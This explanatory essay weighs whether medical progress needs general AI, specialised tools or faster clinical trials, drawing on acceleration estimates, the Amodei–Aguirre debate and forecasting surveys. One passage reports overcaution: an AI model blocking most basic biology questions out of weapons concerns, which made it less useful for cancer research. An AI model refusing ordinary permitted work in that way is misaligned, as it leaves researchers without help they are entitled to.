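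Her example of bad incentives is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020 but that patients still can't get. Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly, to stop bacteria from becoming resistant, so companies earn little from them. Many drugs that look good in the laboratory fail in people, so low earnings may not be the only reason halicin is unavailable. But if they are the main reason, a better AI system would only have produced another antibiotic that companies don't sell.

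### How much faster could laboratory research go?

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, tried to quantify these limits. They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. All except carrying out the experiments are mainly mental. They then searched five years of publications, up to March 2025, for measurements of how much AI and automation had accelerated each task.

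They found 20 such figures in 16 publications, and the figures fell into two groups. Most were either below 3 or far higher, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for mental ones. They took a speed-up of 2 as realistic for existing systems. For future systems, they assumed 25 for physical work and 100 for mental work. They also allowed for time that no technology can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow:

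total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + non-compressible time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, of which three months are non-compressible. The table gives its length in months:

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mental work as now** | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
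| **Mental work 2 times faster** | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **Mental work 100 times faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

An AI system that thought a hundred times faster than people but relied on ordinary laboratories would make this project only three times faster. Reaching the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects would also require laboratories that worked 25 times faster. The project would then take 3.6 months, including three months of waiting for biological processes.

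The high figures should be treated with caution because they come from favourable cases. In one, an AI system wrote an encyclopedia article in 8 minutes, a task that editors said took them 10 to 40 hours. Some also don't come from general-purpose AI. One comes from a robot chemist described in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a person could. This supports the narrow-sufficiency view, since it suggests that specialised automation can provide much of the gain in the laboratory.

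Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight biomedical researchers to apply the high estimates to a project each had led and published in a leading journal. These projects had taken six years on average. Seven researchers thought a hundredfold speed-up in generating hypotheses was too optimistic, and seven thought the same of a 25-fold speed-up in running experiments. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

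However, most of them thought that relying on people for strategic direction would be a minor or insignificant limit. If they are right, keeping people in charge of research, as Aguirre wants, would slow it only slightly. Eight people are too few to settle this, and they had seen a table of published speed-ups before answering, which may have influenced them.

Some of the delays have nothing to do with biology. The review cites one study in which peer review at journals took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper per round. Journals could shorten that wait without any AI.

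### Why faster discovery saves so little time

The same formula applies to a whole drug. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, with three years of discovery followed by seven years of trials.

| Change | Discovery | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
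| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Trials twice as fast | 3 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | 1.54 |
| Discovery ten times faster and one-year trials | 0.3 years | 1 year | 1.3 years | 7.7 |

Doubling the speed of trials would save more time than making discovery instant. Trials in chronic disease could plausibly take seven years. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that most trials in diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's have to follow patients for five or six years, and companies also need time to recruit those patients.

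The lung drug rentosertib is a real example. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite its developer's report that getting from initial discovery to a molecule ready for preclinical testing took 18 months instead of the usual five or six years, which made this stage more than three times faster. But the developer almost certainly chose the molecule before the end of 2022, and the Phase III results are not due until late 2029, so the later stages will take at least seven years. If those stages would have taken just as long without AI, the whole path will be at most about 1.5 times faster.

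### More successes in the same time

AI could also help by raising the share of drugs that work. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 reply to remarks Amodei made in an interview, Ruxandra Teslo stresses that a trial's chance of success is separate from its speed. She puts the chance of success for a drug entering trials at about 10%. If companies can test 100 candidates a year, they will eventually get about ten approvals a year. Raising the success rate to 20% would double that, even if trials took just as long.

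Patients would also get their first effective treatment sooner. Suppose one candidate for a disease enters trials each year, starting now, and trials take seven years. At a 10% success rate, nine candidates fail on average before one works, so the average wait is 9 + 7 = 16 years. At 20%, it is 4 + 7 = 11 years, which is five years shorter even though each trial takes just as long.

Drugs credited to AI have so far done about as well as others in Phase II trials, where choosing better candidates would matter most. Even if AI began helping a company choose better candidates tomorrow, the company would get its first additional approvals in seven years.

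Producing more candidates without improving them might achieve nothing. If AI tripled the number of candidates each year but trials still had room for only 100, there would still be ten approvals, and another 200 candidates would join the queue. Javorsky makes this point about patients, who, unlike molecules, can't be mass-produced. The physician Bess Stillman, whose husband was terminally ill, has testified that recruiting and keeping patients is the biggest bottleneck in the clinical trial system.

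Even drugs that are likely to succeed may go untested because no one will pay for the trial. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can study it in rats that respond to drugs much as people do, and 83.7% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% for all diseases. But only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A Phase III trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to see enough fractures, and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Other factors, such as competition from existing osteoporosis drugs, may also deter investors.

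### Amodei's reply

Amodei anticipated much of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and lists five things that would limit it. He thinks these limits would heavily constrain intelligence at first, but that it would increasingly find ways around most of them.

| Limit | His example | How intelligence might get around it |
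|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more particle collisions | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Only slightly better prediction |
| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or help to create places with less bureaucracy |
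| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei and Javorsky therefore agree about most of the obstacles but disagree about how long they would last, which Amodei calls the key question. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years requires most of the ways around the obstacles to work within a decade. If that took 30 years, Javorsky would be right about what today's patients can expect, even though the obstacles could eventually be overcome, as Amodei predicts.

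Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work is partly right. If a drug's effect doubles, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients. Suppose a trial needs 1,200 patients, recruits 50 a month, and follows the last of them for three years. It takes five years. If the drug were twice as effective, the trial would need 300 patients and take three and a half years, because recruitment would fall from 24 months to six but follow-up would still take three years.

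Whether follow-up can also be shortened depends on the disease. If a cancer kills most patients within a year, doctors would soon notice a drug that kept nearly all of them alive. But to show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers might have to wait many years for untreated people to fall ill. The COVID-19 vaccines, Amodei's example of a fast approval, had unusual advantages. Javorsky notes that people develop symptoms within seven to ten days of exposure, and that scientists had already worked on the underlying technology for more than a decade.

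Follow-up could be shorter with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts whether patients will benefit later. Amodei, Teslo and Javorsky all want better ways to get early answers, and AI could help find them. But as Transformer explains, confirming that a surrogate works requires data from human trials, which would run at their present speed. Confirming that simulations can replace trials requires such data too. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should test these simulations against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models. Intelligence could therefore shorten later trials much more than the first ones.

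Some commenters thought Amodei had conceded too much. One argued that AI systems could do many times more intellectual work on a problem than civilisation has ever done, so nobody should be confident that a given bottleneck is unavoidable. Another suggested that human-like robots could run experiments at least ten times faster. These are fair reasons not to treat current delays as permanent, but they concern what might be possible and give no reason to expect a solution by a particular date.

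People have also failed to use some solutions they already know, and a country that has ignored a good idea for years may not need a more intelligent source of ideas. McCarty points out that biologists often grow DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, although a species from a salt marsh doubles in 9.4 minutes. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without a separate review by the national regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trial sites there can start treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

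Amodei seems to accept that intelligence alone won't remove regulatory delays. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported that he wanted agencies such as the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster. In the essay behind that report, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he predicted that regulators would soon see many treatments "that work really well out of the blue". If governments don't speed up approvals, his original forecast becomes harder to defend.

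### What the limits mean for the dispute

If the limits hold, general AI might add little to medicine in the near term. Suppose that, in the ten-year example, specialised tools make discovery twice as fast and general AI makes it ten times as fast. The treatment takes 8.5 years with the tools and 7.3 with general AI, so forgoing general AI delays it by 1.2 years. That is a much smaller difference than Amodei's forecast suggests, though it is still a long time for somebody who is dying.

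Faster trials would make the choice between the tools and general AI matter more. With one-year trials, the same treatment takes 2.5 years with the tools and 1.3 with general AI. The difference is still 1.2 years per treatment, but medicine often advances by learning from one treatment before designing the next. If trials take seven years, researchers could complete about six such rounds in 50 years with the tools and seven with general AI. If trials take one year, they could complete 20 with the tools and 38 with general AI.

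Slow progress after general AI arrives might mean that we would have lost little by forgoing it, but it wouldn't show that specialised AI is enough. If specialised tools had produced no important treatments either, the view that they are enough would look weaker too.

Javorsky holds the bottleneck view and is also enthusiastic about specialised AI, but the two fit together only if institutions change. She wants more money for tools that find drug targets, predict toxicity and detect cancer early. But her roadmap, AI vs Cancer's *Tackle the Main Blockers to Medical Progress that are Limiting AI Tools*, warns that all of the promising projects "will fail to meet their potential" under current constraints. Her argument that nobody can compress time applies equally to molecules from a specialised system and from a superintelligence. The case for preferring the specialised system therefore has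 to rest on other grounds, such as lower cost or greater safety.

### Observations that would separate the three views

A growing queue of good drug candidates would favour the view that intelligence is not what holds science back. Karen Knudsen, a cancer researcher, already describes American cancer research this way, saying in The Cancer Letter's *The Directors* that "we actually don't have a science problem". She thinks discoveries are accelerating but logistics and a lack of resources keep them from reaching trials.

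The length of the queue for drug trials would be misleading if AI filled it with mediocre molecules. A funder could check this by picking waiting candidates at random and paying for their trials. If they succeeded as often as the candidates companies had chosen to test, the shortage of trial places would be keeping good drugs from patients. If nearly all failed, companies would already be picking the best candidates, and better discovery would still be valuable.

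If drugs chosen by AI succeeded more often but took just as long to develop, that would count against the strongest form of the bottleneck view, because better choices would be producing more treatments within the existing system. The kind of AI that chose the drugs would determine which of the other two views the result favoured.

Reforms that speed up trials without better AI would test the bottleneck view most directly. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that offers some early evidence. The FDA accepts early surrogate measurements in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner increases investment by 7 to 23%. More investment doesn't guarantee more cures, so a better test would measure whether a reform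 increases the number of effective drugs.

| Observation | View it favours | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates wait longer for trial places as AI improves | Bottleneck | Investors doubt that the candidates are good |
| Drugs chosen with specialised AI succeed twice as often, at unchanged speed | Narrow sufficiency | Companies tackled easier diseases |
| Only drugs chosen by general agents succeed more often | General necessity | The agents had better data or larger budgets |
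| A country speeds up its trials and gets more effective drugs without better AI | Bottleneck | Companies moved trials there from other countries |
| General agents invent a quick laboratory test that replaces years of follow-up, after experts with specialised tools have tried and failed | General necessity | The experts had less money or time |

Funders could measure the queue for trial places now, and a country that adopted Australia's rules could see within a year or two whether early trials started sooner. Success rates would take longer to measure. To distinguish a true rate of 20% from a known average of 10%, researchers would have to follow about 90 drugs until each had failed or won approval. In the ten-year example, that would take until seven years after the last drug entered trials.

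## Why has neither side said what would change its mind?

Results that ought to separate the narrow-sufficiency, general-necessity and bottleneck views are easy to list, but no prominent supporter of narrow or general AI seems to have named one that would make them switch sides. Somebody may have done so in an interview or podcast, but the best-known statements of each position contain no such commitment. Several people have, however, made predictions specific enough to be proven wrong.

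### Predictions that could fail

Amodei has made the boldest predictions. Besides a tenfold rise in the rate of major discoveries, he thinks powerful AI might reduce cancer mortality by 95%, as the computer scientist Emma Pierson recounts in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026). But he hasn't said what he would conclude if that didn't happen. Suppose cancer mortality had fallen by only 20% ten years after powerful AI arrived. He could decide that general AI matters less to medicine than he had believed, which would bring him closer to Aguirre's view. Or he could keep his own view and decide that regulators had been too slow or that the AI was weaker than he had thought.

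Amodei's suggestion that the human lifespan might double would be even harder to test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F cancer*, calls the idea "deluded". Amodei accepts that people might not be able to detect a doubling within the decade, so the deadline could pass before anyone knows who was right.

In an interview with Fortune (2025), the cancer researcher Trey Ideker said he expects doctors to be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. Patients whose tumours resist every existing drug would need a new one designed in real time, and he would bet against that being possible by then. The first problem looks suited to a specialised system, and the second might need something broader. Ideker didn't say which kind of AI he expected to solve each problem, so his predictions don't bear directly on the dispute.

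The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have come closest to offering a test. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform society because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They tried to make predictions that would show whether they were right, but did not attach probabilities to them. Their position is nearer to the bottleneck view than to Aguirre's. If general AI transformed medicine within five years, their claim that such change takes decades would be wrong.

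Aguirre writes on Keep The Future Human that people equipped with AI should have "a go at the problem first", which seems to leave room for general AI if they fail. But he doesn't say how long they should have, or which diseases would have to remain uncured for him to count the attempt as a failure.

### Why these predictions haven't become tests

People use the same words for different things. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, compares what three AI leaders mean by curing cancer. Hassabis means that tools like AlphaFold will help scientists develop treatments gradually. Brockman told of a man who used ChatGPT to help him obtain a personalised vaccine for his dog. By her account, Amodei expects AI to train better AI until some model can solve everything, although his own essay is more cautious about how fast the world could change.

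Epidemiologists sometimes call a cancer cured if, after five years, people who had it are statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. Demsas notes that almost all patients with localised breast cancer survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread, so earlier detection alone could bring medicine closer to a cure in this sense. But survival rates can also rise just because doctors count survival from an earlier diagnosis, so deaths from cancer would be a better measure.

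People also use "AI" to mean different things. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, an essay that challenges AI leaders' predictions, complained that it discussed systems much like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders meant very different future systems.

Still, people can agree on definitions when they want to, and Amodei's figures are already fairly precise. Vague language makes many claims hard to test, but it doesn't explain why someone with a testable claim hasn't said what it would mean if the claim proved false.

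Medical outcomes also take a long time to arrive, but people can still say in advance which results would change their minds. Someone could do that today for the Phase III trial of rentosertib, whose results are due in late 2029. Other measures are available sooner. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?*, whose author is enthusiastic about AI, doubts that a quick cure for cancer is a sensible way to judge AI. It notes that the cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years, which is a rise of about 8% a year. Researchers could check regularly whether that rise had slowed.

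The lack of a counterfactual is a more serious difficulty. As Demsas says, ChatGPT didn't make the dog's vaccine or cure the dog. It helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, and nobody knows whether he would have found them without it. Single cases like this can't show what general AI added. An experiment with randomly assigned research teams or a test with sealed discoveries could, and either side could commit to a result from one of these. But they would be expensive, and while nobody has agreed to fund one, both sides can easily avoid committing.

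Money and politics give both sides further reasons not to say what would change their minds. A company that sells general AI gains little by announcing which result would show that its customers don't need it. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), which explains why AI matters for the life sciences, begins with medicine's progress since 1900. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) writes that when Americans turned against data centres, many technology leaders decided they had a "PR problem" and chose curing cancer as their best reply.

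Campaigners for a slowdown have an interest in the opposite answer, because their case is much easier to make if superintelligence can't deliver the promised cures. The Center for Humane Technology notes that if superintelligence really could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it down would essentially be letting people die.

These interests are real but don't explain everything. Amodei wrote his essay in 2024, well before the backlash that Teslo describes. Fifteen years ago he worked in a laboratory that developed early tests for cancer, according to Pierson, whom he once mentored. Aguirre volunteers that slower cures are a real drawback, which someone interested only in winning would probably leave out. People without such interests also rarely say what would change their minds.

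Another possibility is that many of the participants would want the same policy whatever scientists discovered.

### Would the answer change anyone's policy?

Aguirre argues for waiting because people can collect the benefits of general AI later, but if they rush and lose control of it, there may be nobody left to benefit. He wants them to wait for a guarantee of safety, which he defines as a probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. No discovery in biology could provide that guarantee, so research on controlling AI would be much more likely to change his policy than a new cancer drug.

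The obvious reply is that people who die during the wait can't benefit later. About 150,000 people die each day, or roughly 55 million a year. Over ten years, that would equal about one in 15 of the people now alive. General AI wouldn't prevent all of those deaths, and specialised tools would prevent some without it. The harm from waiting is the number of deaths that general AI would prevent and specialised tools would not, and the two sides disagree about that number.

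This can be put as a rough formula. Counting only people alive today, waiting saves lives if

*r* > (*L* × *T*) ÷ *N*

Here *r* is how much waiting reduces the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, *L* is the number of additional deaths a year that general AI would prevent, *T* is the length of the wait in years, and *N* is the world's population. The table uses a ten-year wait, a population of 8.3 billion, and illustrative values of *L*.

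| Deaths a year that general AI would prevent and tools would not | Reduction in risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 5.5 million (a tenth of all deaths) | 0.7 points |
| 27.5 million (half) | 3.3 points |
| 55 million (all) | 6.6 points |

Someone who thinks that a ten-year wait would reduce the risk by ten percentage points should favour waiting whatever the science shows, because even the prevention of every death on Earth wouldn't outweigh it. No scientific result is a crux for that person. But for someone who expects a reduction of half a point, the scientific question is decisive. They should wait if general AI would save an extra million lives a year, and go ahead if it would save five million. (Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, since a catastrophe would prevent them from existing.)

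Pierson has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people, because she carries a mutation that greatly increases her risk of the disease. Surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before her essay appeared in The Atlantic. Yet she hopes for delays in building superhuman AI. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because data are limited and trials are slow, and she thinks society isn't ready for the other effects of superhuman AI. She writes that she would "cheer" for its arrival if curing cancer were its only result. Proof that general AI could cure cancer would remove her first reason for wanting delays but not her second.

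She also describes a case in which the risks of a general model reduced its benefits. Anthropic feared that people would use Claude Fable 5 to make biological weapons, so it initially blocked most basic questions about biology. That made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. An estimate of what general AI will do for medicine therefore has to account for uses that developers will block because they consider them too risky.

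Teslo, who has a background in biology, considers curing disease a noble mission, but not one worth most people permanently losing their sense of purpose. She also doubts that a cure would win the public over, because she thinks people mainly fear losing control over their lives and their place in society. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64% worried about AI taking jobs, and a poll in which people strongly preferred new jobs to income support. These results are good evidence that people value work for more than money, but they don't show what people would give up for a cure. A parent with a sick child might answer differently from someone worried about losing their job.

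A scientific result might do little to change either side's position. At the Future of Life Institute, Javorsky argues that superintelligence won't cure cancer soon, and Aguirre argues that people should wait even if it would. A rapid cure from general AI would refute her argument but not his. Amodei might be equally hard to persuade, since medicine is only one of the benefits he expects from powerful AI. If specialised tools turned out to be enough for medicine, he could still want to build powerful AI to reduce poverty.

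### Rivals who agreed on a test in advance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Neuroscientists have since used it on a question even more abstract than whether science needs general AI. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared two accounts of how the brain produces conscious experience.

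Supporters of integrated information theory think that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and that it is located mainly towards the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a major role in this.

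Leading supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to choose the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results. Neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Most were healthy volunteers, but 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

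| Question | Integrated information prediction | Global workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mainly at the back | At the front too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the direction a face was pointing showed up clearly only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active; the front responded to the start but not the end |
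| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory; a second, exploratory measure partly supported the global workspace |

Both theories failed in ways that their supporters had agreed in advance would count against them. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted response both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. The researchers also didn't find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory requires.

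The neutral researchers declined to name a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim. They suggested that the missing synchrony might reflect sparse measurements, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The objection is reasonable, but they had accepted the test before they saw the data. Supporters of global workspace theory also published their own interpretation, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026).

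*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that all three predictions tested were fairly peripheral to the theories, since they concerned particular patterns of brain activity. A theorist can give up such a prediction and keep the central idea. Amodei could likewise keep his central idea by blaming the laboratories if discoveries did not increase tenfold.

Kahneman had warned the team that nobody was likely to switch sides, even after a clear win for one theory, as Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports. But he thought such projects could be valuable because people outside them might be persuaded, according to Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*. The rivals have kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes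 plans for further tests in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include supporters of both theories.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree work together to test their claims. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, but often better understood when each one applied. One said that people don't change their minds much but "open them a little wider". Nobody from an abandoned project responded, so the survey may make the method look more successful than it is.

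### Measuring how far minds move

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach with people who disagreed about AI risk, and recorded their beliefs before and after. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants read, debated and looked for cruxes, especially questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

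The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate may have caused little of even this small convergence, since many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. They suggest that no single question does much better because, if one did, the groups would already disagree less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is an even chance that evaluators will discover dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. If the discovery would raise their estimate to 24%, its absence should lower it to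 16%, because the two possibilities have to average 20%. If they expected to end up at 24% either way, their estimate should already be 24%.

If Aguirre thought that general agents would probably soon far outperform experts with specialised tools, and that this would prove him wrong, he should already have mostly changed his mind. We should therefore expect each side to name only results that it considers unlikely.

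The project did show where the participants disagreed. Both the worried group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was about how quickly the world can change, which also divides Amodei from people who hold the bottleneck view.

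The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about AI safety research, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power or help people to develop lethal technologies. Both groups gave little weight to near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, although people often argue about these. Both thought it would be highly informative to see whether their peers changed their minds, which is a reason to recruit participants for the dispute about science whom others on their side trust.

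These estimates also show whose view could depend on the scientific answer. If a catastrophe means that everyone dies, the worried group's median member should favour a ten-year wait even if general AI could prevent every death, provided that waiting removes at least a third of the risk. For the median sceptic, waiting could be justified only if it removed all of the risk and general AI would save fewer than about a million extra lives a year. The estimates came from 22 people in 2023, and staff at the project's funder helped find the worried group, so the results don't represent the views of the public or of experts today.

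Amodei and Aguirre could adapt the method to the test with sealed discoveries. Before the test began, each would write down how many problems he expected the agent and the experts to solve, and which policy he would support after each possible result. Aguirre might write that he would oppose building general AI even if the agent solved every problem and the experts solved none. Amodei might write that he would continue building it even if the experts did just as well as the agent. Both answers would be legitimate, and a legislator would know to ask Aguirre about risk and Amodei about the benefits he expects outside medicine.

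## How could forecasters turn the dispute into questions that can be settled?

Forecasters can write questions about AI and science without waiting for Amodei and Aguirre to agree on a test. They can give each question a deadline and resolution criteria (written rules for deciding the answer), then record what supporters of each view expect. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Rosenberg and colleagues ran their project on AI risk, has surveyed experts about AI since June 2025. Its questions are more precise than most public claims about AI, but its main questions on science and health don't distinguish specialised AI from general AI.

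### What forecasters already ask

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

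The panel's second survey, in August and September 2025, was about science. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these median forecasts from 277 experts:

| Question | By or in 2027 | By or in 2030 | By or in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

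The experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution above 80%, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of new drug sales, while another quarter expected 10% or less. The median superforecaster said 45%.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution only a year after the survey, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. Experts with low forecasts had often argued that such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that existing language models could not make. Experts with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as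 Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was roughly right about the date, although another company solved it first.

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one low forecast doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. But the institute will probably have to record that AI had not solved a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Its rules require a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

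In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that Clay recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. He therefore gave the 2027 question a 2% chance of resolving yes. If Clay follows its rules, he will get an almost perfect score on it, even though AI helped to solve two of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

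The drug question has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't separate specialised AI from general AI. The institute counts a drug as AI-discovered if its developers made significant use of AI in processes that "would likely not have occurred without post-2022 AI capabilities". It lists AlphaFold 3, a specialised system, as an example, but a drug whose target was suggested by a chatbot could count too. If AI-discovered drugs took half the market in 2040, supporters of specialised and general AI could both cite the result as evidence for their view.

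Even the answer for 2027 may depend on the definition. Nimbus identified the psoriasis drug zasocitinib in 2020, so it shouldn't count. But the institute's background notes cite the Boston Consulting Group's analysis of earlier AI-discovered molecules, and one expert took that as a sign that older methods would qualify. Another asked whether conventional statistical techniques counted as AI. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so an average drug would account for roughly 1% of the sales from two years of approvals. Since the median forecast for 2027 was only 1.6%, the decision whether to count one drug could affect the answer more than any progress in AI.

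In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what would happen to people's health if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. About 2.5 million people died of these diseases in 2023. The median forecasts for US life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years if progress was slow and 95 if it was rapid, compared with 79 now.

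These forecasts come closer to the disagreement between Aguirre and Amodei. When the panel began, the institute described slow progress as a world where AI helps with reading and data analysis while human-run laboratories still make nearly all the breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, autonomous researchers do years of work in months or less. But Aguirre wants people to push specialised tools as far as they will go, and neither scenario describes that. So we can't use the gap of more than a million deaths a year to estimate what the world would lose by following his advice.

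Many of the forecasters also doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main cause of any near-term fall in deaths, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems. Several thought AI might save lives by making poor countries richer. If they are right, deaths from these diseases are a poor measure of what either kind of AI has done for medical research.

### Where forecasters and question writers have gone wrong

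In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of a randomised trial with its results. In the trial, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three most important were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus in human cells. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025.

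| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Those percentages correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a modest benefit, but if the forecast of 27% had been right, about 20 people with language models would have succeeded. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who already know how to handle cells, or about the much better models of late 2026.

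Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about benchmarks, underestimating AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's scores had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In spring 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

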